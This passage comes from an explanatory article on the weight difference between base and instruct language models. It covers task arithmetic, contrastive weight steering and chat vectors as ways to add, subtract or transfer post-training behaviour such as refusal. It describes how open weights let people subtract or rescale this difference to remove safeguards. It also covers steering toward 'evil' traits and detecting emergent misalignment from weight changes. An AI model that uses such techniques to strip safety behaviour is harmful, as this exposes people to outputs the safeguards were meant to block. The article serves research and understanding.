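# Removing and transplanting safety behavior through the weight difference between base and instruct models

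## Base models, instruct models and the difference between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have a few billion weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. Many developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, and they often publish two versions. The base model has learned only to predict text. The instruct model, also called the chat model, starts as a copy of the base model and is trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both versions normally have the same layout, so anyone who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other, number by number. The resulting weight difference records everything the further training changed. Researchers use it to study where refusal comes from and to move trained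 behavior between models. It also affects how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards.

### How developers make the two versions

Pretraining is the first and most expensive phase of training. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during pretraining, and the final checkpoint is the base model.

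Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, usually in three stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper built on one such pipeline, defines all three. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to pairs of prompts and good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its most common form, direct preference optimization, makes the better response more probable and the worse one less so. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each, either from a rule (such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct) or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. Recipes vary, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning with a reward model instead of direct preference optimization so that the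 training signal acts on the model's own responses rather than a fixed dataset.

The best-documented example is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and checkpoints for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that base training took about 47 days for the 32-billion-weight version and post-training took about 9 more.

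This pipeline has no separate stage for safety training and instead includes a small share of safety data in the ordinary stages. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, a variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.27 million prompts. Roughly 42% of these were math and science, 30% code, 20% chat and precise instruction following, and 4% safety. Preference training used 200,000 prompts, about 6% of them safety. The reinforcement learning data covered math, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Yet when the team ran reinforcement learning about three times as long on the 32-billion-weight version, its score on their safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Some of the general chat prompts may have touched on safety, so this is not clean evidence that safety improves without safety data, but it does suggest that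 the amount of safety data in a stage poorly predicts how much the stage changes safety behavior.

### How each version responds

Given the request "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms," an instruct model explains photosynthesis, while a base model produces a likely continuation of the text. On the internet, such a sentence often appears in a list of homework questions, so the base model may continue with "Explain the difference between respiration and photosynthesis" and several similar questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, shows this contrast with the base and instruct versions of a 3-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral.

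A base model has essentially no trained refusals, because refusing is something an assistant does in reply to a user, and nobody has yet trained the base model to be an assistant. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, state that base models do not follow instructions by default and, in particular, do not refuse harmful requests.

Base models also refuse some harmful requests, though fewer than their chat or instruct versions do. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and found that they refused 48% on average, against 90% for the matching chat models. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests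 and the instruct version 98%. They also tested a version that another team had made from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning alone. It refused 99%, so refusal does not require the later stages of post-training.

Base models are trained to predict text, yet they sometimes refuse harmful requests. One possible explanation is that transcripts of ChatGPT conversations, including refusals, had leaked into the web pages on which newer models train. Readers of the article by Kissane and colleagues suggested another, that developers now filter unsafe text out of pretraining data and add synthetic text and instruction examples. Neither explains everything. LLaMA 1, which Meta trained on web data from before ChatGPT's release, also refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. A follow-up check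 posted under the article found that Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of requests. With an introductory line describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, although many of those refusals were claims of not understanding the request.

Base models seem to refuse by imitating an assistant character when the surrounding text suggests one, and these refusals are fragile, as one would expect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first few tokens of an Olmo 3 base model's reply and let it write the rest. The model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one opening and 42.4% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Post-training makes refusals much more consistent, though not unbreakable.

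### What the weight difference contains

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The weight difference is then

Δ = θ(instruct) − θ(base)

with one entry for every weight, so that the difference between two 7-billion-weight models is itself a list of 7 billion numbers. Adding Δ to the base model gives back the instruct model exactly. Researchers have also found that they can add such differences to other models, scale them or subtract them, a practice known as task arithmetic.

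Nothing in Δ marks which numbers do what. It mixes together at least the following:

- the chat format, meaning the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's;
- the habit of treating a request as something to carry out;
- style, such as tone, length and layout;
- skills, especially in math and code;
- refusal of harmful requests.

The Olmo 3 data mix shows roughly how the training examples are divided among categories, but a category with 4% of the prompts doesn't necessarily account for 4% of the change in the weights. Some behaviors may need only a small adjustment because the base model nearly has them already.

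Wang and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model solved 42% of the problems on a standard math test, but 78% when they fixed only the first two tokens of its reply to an opening that often precedes careful reasoning in the training data. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the base and trained models made similar predictions given the same preceding text. So much of what looked like a new skill was an existing one that the model now used more often. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model and found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so the result may not hold for the longer training pipelines behind most instruct models.

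Factual knowledge also seems to stay largely in the same place when a base model is turned into an instruct model. Du and colleagues located where in Llama-3.1-8B swapping the internal state changed whether the model labeled a statement true or false. The maps of these locations in the base and instruct versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on every dataset tested.

Base models are increasingly not a clean starting point for the subtraction. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and reasoning examples into the last part of base training to prepare the model for later training. Whatever the model learned from that data is in both checkpoints and cancels out of Δ, so Δ contains only part of what makes an instruct model behave like one.

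### Low-rank adapters

Developers who want to adapt a finished model rarely adjust all its weights. They often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. If W is one of these, the method leaves W untouched and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W. The rank, r, is small. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a full update has 16 million numbers. With r = 10, B and A together have 80,000, or half of one percent as many, but the update can change the matrix's output along at most ten independent directions.

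Users can keep an adapter in a small separate file, to attach or detach as needed, or add it permanently to W. Either way, the adapter is also a weight difference, but a compact one from a single round of fine-tuning. This makes adapters well suited to storing one narrow behavior. By contrast, the full difference between a base and an instruct model usually comes from training that could change every weight.

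### How researchers measure safety

Most of the evidence on this subject consists of three rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The first two do not add up to 100%, especially for base models, because a model that replies to a harmful request with nonsense has neither refused nor answered.

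Over-refusal matters because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) illustrate over-refusal with two questions, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that has learned to react to the word "shoot" will decline both. They trace part of the problem to the stock refusal sentence in safety training data, which leads models to rely on surface cues. Training only on the explanation of why a request is harmful reduced false refusals at a similar level of safety. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

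Researchers have to decide whether each response counts as a refusal or as harmful. The simplest method is to search the start of the response for phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry." Du and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues both used it for the refusal rates above. It misses refusals in unusual wording and doesn't measure whether the remaining responses were harmful. So researchers commonly use another language model to classify each response based on both the request and the response.

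These judges don't agree closely with each other. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models over long conversations, compared the verdicts of several judges on the same responses and found only moderate correlation between any two. The choice of judge can even reverse which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

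The harshest assessment is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked four judges against human labels for 6,642 responses from models under attack. On a balanced subset, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that a fifth judge had marked as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on only 1,437 of them. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its distribution of scores fits the counts.) Obvious refusals, which judges classify easily, were mostly absent, so the near-chance result cannot be generalized to everyday responses. It still shows that reported attack success rates can be far too high, particularly for attacks that generate thousands of responses and need only one that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. The paper proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share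 of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. A reported 60% would become 30% if people confirmed half. This correction does not account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

Comparisons of refusal rates between a base model, an instruct model and an edited version of either call for some caution because the judge scoring the responses can make errors. Such errors could explain a gap of five or ten points between two methods scored by one judge, but not a fall in refusals from 98% to 1%.

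### What open weights allow

A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can block harmful requests and responses with filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and fix a flaw for all users at once. The model's trained refusals are therefore one of several protections.

With open weights, those other layers are optional. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on a private computer without filters or monitoring, and can change any of its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that this makes the safeguards of open-weight models much easier to remove. It also stresses that a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies people have already made, even if a hosting platform takes down the file. A developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.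 Open weights also have large benefits. Outside researchers can look for flaws, communities can adapt a model to languages that big companies neglect, and hospitals or law firms can process sensitive data without sending it to a third party.

A person with only the instruct model can already edit or retrain it. When a developer also publishes the base model, as NVIDIA and Alibaba have for some recent models listed in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), anyone can calculate exactly how post-training changed the weights. This raises the scientific question of what the weight difference reveals about how safety training works, and the practical question of what people can do more easily once that difference is public.

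## Task arithmetic: adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates

Task arithmetic works with the weight difference from any round of fine-tuning, not only the one between a base and an instruct model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method and called this difference a task vector:

τ = θ(tuned) − θ(start)

To edit a model with weights θ, they add a scaled copy of the task vector:

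θ(new) = θ + ατ

Here θ can be the starting model or another model with the same layout. The person making the edit chooses α, usually by testing several values. When θ is the starting model, α = 1 gives exactly the tuned model and α = 0 changes nothing. Values in between apply part of the fine-tuning, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values push the model in the opposite direction. The edit requires no training, only one multiplication and one addition per weight. The weight difference Δ between a base and an instruct model is the task vector for all of post-training.

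### Negation, addition and analogy

In the best-known experiment, Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They generated 1,000 texts with the edited model and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. To check for general damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

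| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | above 10 billion |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Training the model directly against toxic comments removed toxic outputs only by severely damaging the model. Subtraction also worked better than fine-tuning on polite text. The numbers are small, though, with about 48 toxic texts before the edit and 8 after. Perplexity is also a weak test of whether a model has kept its abilities.

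The same team tested negation on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Subtracting task vectors for eight image classification tasks, one at a time, cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on those tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

If adding a fine-tuning update to a model's weights adds a behavior, subtracting the update can in principle remove it, whether the behavior is refusal or toxicity.

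Adding several task vectors to one model gives it several skills. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of the image task vectors to CLIP, the combined models kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2%.

Developers can also combine task vectors into analogies. Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews labeled positive or negative, but only unlabeled Yelp reviews. The developer can take the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, add the vector from training on plain Yelp text and subtract the one from training on plain Amazon text. For a small text model, this raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 88.6% to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% from training on labeled Yelp reviews.

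### A toy example

A toy model with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a and then by b. For an input of 1, the output is a × b, which we can treat as a toxicity score. The starting model has a = 1 and b = 1, for a score of 1. Fine-tuning on toxic text moves the weights to 1.2 and 1.1, for a score of 1.32. The task vector is therefore τ = (0.2, 0.1).

| α | a | b | Actual score (a × b) | Straight-line estimate (1 + 0.3α) |
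|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.00 | −3.50 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.155 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

For α between −1 and 1, the score changes almost linearly with α. Subtracting the vector lowers the score by 0.28, nearly as much as adding it raises the score. Farther from zero, the linear estimate fails. At α = −15, the score is the same as at α = 0, although both weights have changed a great deal.

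### Why it works

A large model's output depends on its weights in a very complicated way, so it is surprising that simple addition does anything useful. Part of the explanation is that almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. In symbols, if f(θ) is some output of the model,

f(θ + ατ) ≈ f(θ) + α ∇f(θ)·τ

The gradient ∇f(θ) lists how quickly the output changes as each weight increases. The dot product ∇f·τ multiplies the gradient and τ entry by entry and adds the results. In the toy model, the gradient at the start is (1, 1), so ∇f·τ = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the estimate 1 + 0.3α. As long as this first-order approximation holds, doubling α doubles the effect, a negative α reverses it, and the effects of two task vectors add up.

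The actual score in the toy model differs from the estimate by 0.02α², so doubling α quadruples the error. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) derives a similar limit for language models edited with scaled low-rank adapters. Its upper bound on the error in a layer's activations grows with the square of the scaling and also depends on how sharply the activations curve as the weights change.

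Fine-tuning tends to make only small changes to the weights, because it starts from a model that is already good and adjusts it gently. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, by moving the weights against the gradient of that loss. After a single step computed on the whole dataset, the task vector is the negative of this gradient times the step size, so adding the vectors for two tasks is the same as taking one training step on both tasks together. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that this remains approximately true for longer training and that, on image tasks, the first pass through the data largely sets the direction of the whole update.

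The straight-line account is incomplete, however, because the curved part of the model's response also contributes a lot to the result. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested the account by replacing CLIP models with their first-order approximations and adding the same eight task vectors. Adding the vectors raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, but only to 57.1% in its approximation.

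They argued that task arithmetic instead needs what they called weight disentanglement. If one task vector comes from fine-tuning on traffic signs and another from fine-tuning on satellite photos, adding both to a disentangled model has the same effect on traffic signs as adding only the first, the same effect on satellite photos as adding only the second, and no effect on any other image. The model's response to each vector can be nonlinear, as long as each vector affects only its own kind of input.

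Pretraining seems to produce this property. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a randomly initialized network, the copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. But adding their task vectors to the original network gave an average accuracy of only 5.5%, compared with 5.3% before any training.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) suggest that pretrained models might be disentangled because they use separate internal features for separate tasks, so updating the features for one task does not change those for another. They prove that this separation is sufficient for disentanglement, but the proof assumes the first-order approximation, and they acknowledge that real models rarely separate tasks so cleanly.

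This theory fits image tasks better than post-training. Traffic signs and satellite photos are clearly different inputs, whereas post-training changes how a model responds to nearly every prompt. Refusal also has to work for requests on any subject, including chemistry, code and medicine, so it has no separate set of inputs.

### Why it breaks

Interference occurs when one task's vector changes the model's behavior on another task. If the toy model has a third weight, c, which affects its math answers but not its toxicity score, adding a math update of (0, 0, 0.3) leaves toxicity unchanged. But if math training also changes b, so that the update is (0, 0.2, 0.3), the toxicity score of the toxic version rises from 1.32 to 1.56, although nobody trained the model on more toxic text. Liu and colleagues describe interference in the same way. To a first approximation, it is the product of one task's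 vector and the gradient of the output on another task's inputs, and it is zero only if the update avoids the weights that matter for those inputs.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and they suggested that this limits interference. Vectors for related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers, overlapped more.

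The toxicity result looks weaker on a newer model, probably because of interference. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B with two toxicity tests and four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Subtracting the plain task vector cut the toxicity score from 51.4 to 17.3 on one test but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on the other. The average score on the four ability tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. A model fine-tuned on toxic text likely also learns a good deal about ordinary language, and subtraction removes that too.

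The team then compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tuned models and subtracted only the part that the others did not share. The two toxicity scores fell to 5.9 and 32.1, while average ability stayed above 34. So isolating the part of a vector specific to a behavior can remove more of that behavior with less loss of ability, at least when the behavior is as distinctive as toxic language.

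An edit can go wrong when α is too large, in real models as well as in the toy model. In CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found little interaction between tasks close to the starting weights, but much more once α went above 1. The best α was typically below 1. Damirchi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with negative values. Stronger subtraction kept reducing toxicity, but past a certain point it also made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

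Adding an update from one model to another has no predictable effect if the models don't share a pretrained ancestor, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. A weight that helps detect questions in one model may sit in the same position as a weight that handles punctuation in the other. All the experiments by Ilharco and colleagues therefore combined models that started from the same pretrained model. The chat vector, which carries a whole post-training update to another model, normally relies on shared ancestry for the same reason.

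The gains can be modest even within a lineage. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They merged up to twelve versions at a time with six methods and ran the merged models on 16 standard tests. Plain task arithmetic was the only method that reliably beat the starting model, usually by less than 1% on average. More elaborate methods designed to prevent interference did no better than the starting model in most cases. The fine-tuned versions had overlapping or conflicting purposes, unlike the clearly separated image tasks of the earlier studies.

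### Contrastive weight steering

A task vector contains everything the model learned from a dataset, including its topics, format and typical length. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a 2025 article by Fierro and Roger, describes a simple way to cancel much of this. They start from one model and fine-tune two copies with low-rank adapters. One copy trains on answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other on answers that show its opposite. They then subtract one copy from the other:

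w = θ(trait) − θ(opposite)

If one copy learned s + t and the other learned s − t, where s is the shared material and t is the trait component, the difference is (s + t) − (s − t) = 2t. In practice, s cancels only approximately because the two copies don't learn exactly the same shared material. The resulting vector can strengthen or weaken the trait in the original model or in others fine-tuned from it. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to adapters meant to carry safety behavior.

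Fierro and Roger produced the training answers by instructing the model to show the trait or its opposite while answering simple questions, then removed the instruction before training. They wanted to know whether a vector learned from such a narrow set of examples would work in quite different situations. They mainly compared their method with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs.

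Activation steering had surprisingly little effect on sycophancy in unfamiliar situations. Weight steering worked better, particularly at changing the substance of an answer and not just its tone. When used to steer toward "evil" behavior, activation steering also carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions, and the model's written reasoning more often failed to match its final answer.

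To test refusal directly, the team trained a model never to refuse grade-school math problems, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests worded like such problems. They had only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests to use as data. Weight steering restored the refusals, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the math training also generalized surprisingly far.

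The vectors may also help with monitoring. Fine-tuning on some narrow datasets makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured how closely the weight change from each fine-tune aligned with their "evil" vector. With a few exceptions, this measure separated fine-tunes on such datasets from harmless ones, without requiring a prompt that triggered bad behavior.

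These results are promising, but the tasks were simple, the main comparison used only one kind of activation steering, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. In an informal replication that a reader posted under the article, weight steering beat a carefully written prompt and five other steering methods but did worse than eight methods that act on activations.

Kunda and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a small weight update has the same effect as adding a vector to a layer's activations. This vector depends on the input, whereas ordinary activation steering adds the same one every time, which may partly explain why weight steering generalized further. However, when they averaged the input-dependent vectors into fixed ones, the fixed vectors still controlled behavior more accurately than existing activation methods. So some of the weakness of activation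 steering may come from how researchers usually find the vectors.

### Between the base and the instruct checkpoint

Most of the evidence comes from short fine-tunes on narrow tasks. Post-training is much longer and changes many things at once, so it is less obvious that its weight difference can be scaled smoothly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on models with about 7 billion weights from two families. They used the full difference between the base and instruct models for Qwen2.5, but only the change from supervised fine-tuning for OLMo-2.

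They measured how well a model can answer at random when asked to, such as by giving A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and calculated how far the answers were from the requested mix, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. A model that always answered A in this example would score 0.3. Only the weights changed between runs. The table gives the average over five such tasks.

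| α | 0 (base) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (tuned) | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The models became steadily worse at this as α increased, apart from a negligible dip at the first step for OLMo-2. They increasingly favored a single answer. In Qwen2.5, that answer's average probability rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.85 in the released model (α = 1) and 0.95 at α = 1.25. So the models between the two checkpoints behave like intermediate versions, and going past the released model exaggerates what post-training did.

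The change is gradual but not always proportional to α. For OLMo-2, the last step, from α = 1 to 1.25, added 0.093 to the error, more than the whole move from the base model to the tuned one. Jang and colleagues did not measure refusal. Because a model either refuses a given request or doesn't, a smooth change in the weights could still change the refusal rate suddenly.

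## Chat vectors: moving a whole post-training update to another model

Post-training needs large sets of instructions, good responses and human preferences, which barely exist in most languages. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build a chat model in a new language despite this shortage. They took a version of Meta's Llama 2 with further pretraining in that language and added the whole weight difference between the original Llama 2 and its official chat version, which they named the chat vector. If this works as intended, the new model gains conversation skills and refusals without any post-training of its own.

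The method has three steps:

1. Continue training the base model on ordinary text in the new language. The resulting weights, θ(language), belong to a model that knows the language but does not reliably follow instructions.
2. Compute the weight difference Δ between the base model and the official instruct model.
3. Add the difference to the language model: θ(new) = θ(language) + Δ.

The last step is equivalent to

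θ(new) = θ(base) + [θ(language) − θ(base)] + Δ

so the method adds two task vectors to one base model, one for the language and one for post-training. The sum works well only if the two don't interfere.

### What must match

The two models need the same number of layers and the same dimensions, since otherwise some weights have no counterpart to add to. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) also requires the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A model stores one row of weights for each token it can read and another for each token it can write. Developers often add tokens for a new language because the original vocabulary breaks its words into many small pieces. The matrices that hold these rows then differ in size between the two models.

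Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with Breeze-7B, a Traditional Chinese descendant of the Mistral 7B model. They left out the two vocabulary matrices and added the rest of the chat vector, scaled by 0.5. GPT-4 rated the result 7.77 out of 10, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version.

Leaving out these matrices can hurt the model's performance, because they also hold the weights for the chat format's special markers. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, tested the effect of these marker weights in an alternative method that needs no base model. They trained a chat model directly on text in the new language, mixed its weights with those of the original chat model and copied back the original marker weights. Without the copying, Llama 3.1 8B solved 37% of English math problems instead of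 58%.

They developed this alternative partly because a chat vector requires both the base and chat checkpoints, and some developers publish only the chat model. They cite Phi-3 and Phi-4, whose base models Microsoft withheld for safety reasons.

### Why separately trained models cannot exchange updates

One obstacle is that separately trained models have their neurons in different orders. Suppose a tiny model computes a refusal score from two neurons. In model A, neuron 1 is active when a request is harmful and neuron 2 when it is long. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both models start with output weights of (0, 0), so neither refuses anything. Safety training changes model A's output weights to (1, 0), and it now refuses harmful requests. Adding the same update to model B makes it refuse long requests and answer short harmful ones. The correct update for model B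 is (0, 1).

The same holds for any layer of neurons. If a layer multiplies its input by W₁, adds b₁, applies a fixed function to each neuron and passes the result to W₂, then these changes leave the output exactly as it was:

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Here P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, and Pᵀ reverses the reordering. A layer with 10,000 neurons has 10,000! possible orders, a number with more than 35,000 digits. Training from a random start produces one of these orders by chance. Further training normally changes the neurons' weights without reordering them, so models trained from the same starting model keep the same order.

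Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tested transferring updates between models that don't share a pretrained base. They took two CLIP image models with the same design but different pretraining data, fine-tuned the first on four tasks, and added each update to the second. They repeated this after reordering each update to match the second model's neurons as closely as possible.

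| Task | Second model alone | With the plain update | With the reordered update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photos | 49.0% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Textures | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| House numbers | 46.0% | 24.0% | 49.6% |

The plain updates either hurt performance or had no effect. Reordering the neurons helped, but only slightly given that the first model reached well above 95% on every task except textures after fine-tuning. So neuron order is only part of the problem. Models with different training data probably also develop different internal features, which no reordering can match up. Newer methods, such as the one in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026), are meant to translate updates between models more flexibly than reordering does.

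### Why a common ancestor may not be enough

Even checkpoints from a single training run can be too far apart for an update to transfer well. OLMo 2 7B was pretrained in a long general stage, then a short stage with better data and more math and science. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took five checkpoints from this pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 math examples, and added the resulting updates to the other checkpoints. The table shows how well the final checkpoint solved grade-school math problems with these updates added.

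| Update added to the final checkpoint | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From 300,000 steps into the general stage | 19.6% |
| From 600,000 steps into the general stage | 17.3% |
| From the end of the general stage (929,000 steps) | 70.3% |
| From halfway through the second stage | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning, for comparison | 75.5% |

An update from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than fine-tuning the target checkpoint itself, while updates from much earlier checkpoints ruined its math performance. Transfer also depended on direction. The update from the end of the general stage helped both later checkpoints, but updates from those checkpoints did not help the earlier one.

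Lin and colleagues explain this by linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. The same change to the weights tends to have a similar effect on models connected in this way.

They also added OLMo 2's complete post-training update to earlier checkpoints. On an instruction-following test, a checkpoint that still scored at chance on general knowledge improved only from 12.2 to 13.3. A checkpoint from the end of the general stage rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the official instruct model's 75.6. The update therefore adjusts features that the base model must already have, rather than supplying a complete assistant. For refusal, these features presumably include some way of recognizing a harmful request.

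### The original experiments on safety

Huang and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and also fine-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses written by GPT-4. To test safety, they asked each version 200 questions in each of seven risk categories, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were safe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in the four categories with the largest differences.

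| Version | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Privacy and property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% |
| The same, plus the chat vector | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Chinese pretraining plus the chat vector | 13.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 chat with Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Adding the chat vector to a model fine-tuned in Chinese cut unsafe answers about insults from 132 to 15 out of 200, and about crime from 75 to 5. Unsafe answers were already rare in the other three categories (physical harm, mental health and ethics).

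The last row shows the more obvious approach of training the finished chat model in Chinese. This produced almost six times as many unsafe answers about crime as adding the vector at the end. The extra training seems to weaken the safety behavior, and adding the vector afterward avoids that.

The vector added other abilities too. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges, but in an example conversation, the model with the vector retained a detail the user had mentioned earlier, while Llama 2 chat with Chinese training did not.

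These results do not show how often the models refused, because harmless or nonsensical replies also count as safe. The team did not test for over-refusal either.

The method also failed in some settings. For example, adding the vector to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, an existing Chinese model, often made it reply in English. The next table covers the same safety questions.

| Version of Chinese-LLaMA | Answers in Chinese | Unsafe: insults | Unsafe: crime |
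|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining plus the full vector | 20.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Pretraining plus half the vector | 99.9% | 47.5% | 17.0% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, no vector | 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning plus the full vector | 48.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning plus half the vector | 100% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the full vector gave safe answers, but about four in five were not in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed the language but lost most of the safety. It also cut GPT-4's rating of the model's general helpfulness from 7.07 to 4.61, so the half-strength vector was probably too weak to turn this base model into a competent assistant. After fine-tuning, the half-strength vector gave answers that were both safe and in Chinese, but the fine-tuned model was already fairly safe, so the vector had little to improve.

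The English replies did not affect the Traditional Chinese model's best result, because with both fine-tuning and the full vector, it answered every safety question in Chinese.

### Moving post-training to a new version of the base model

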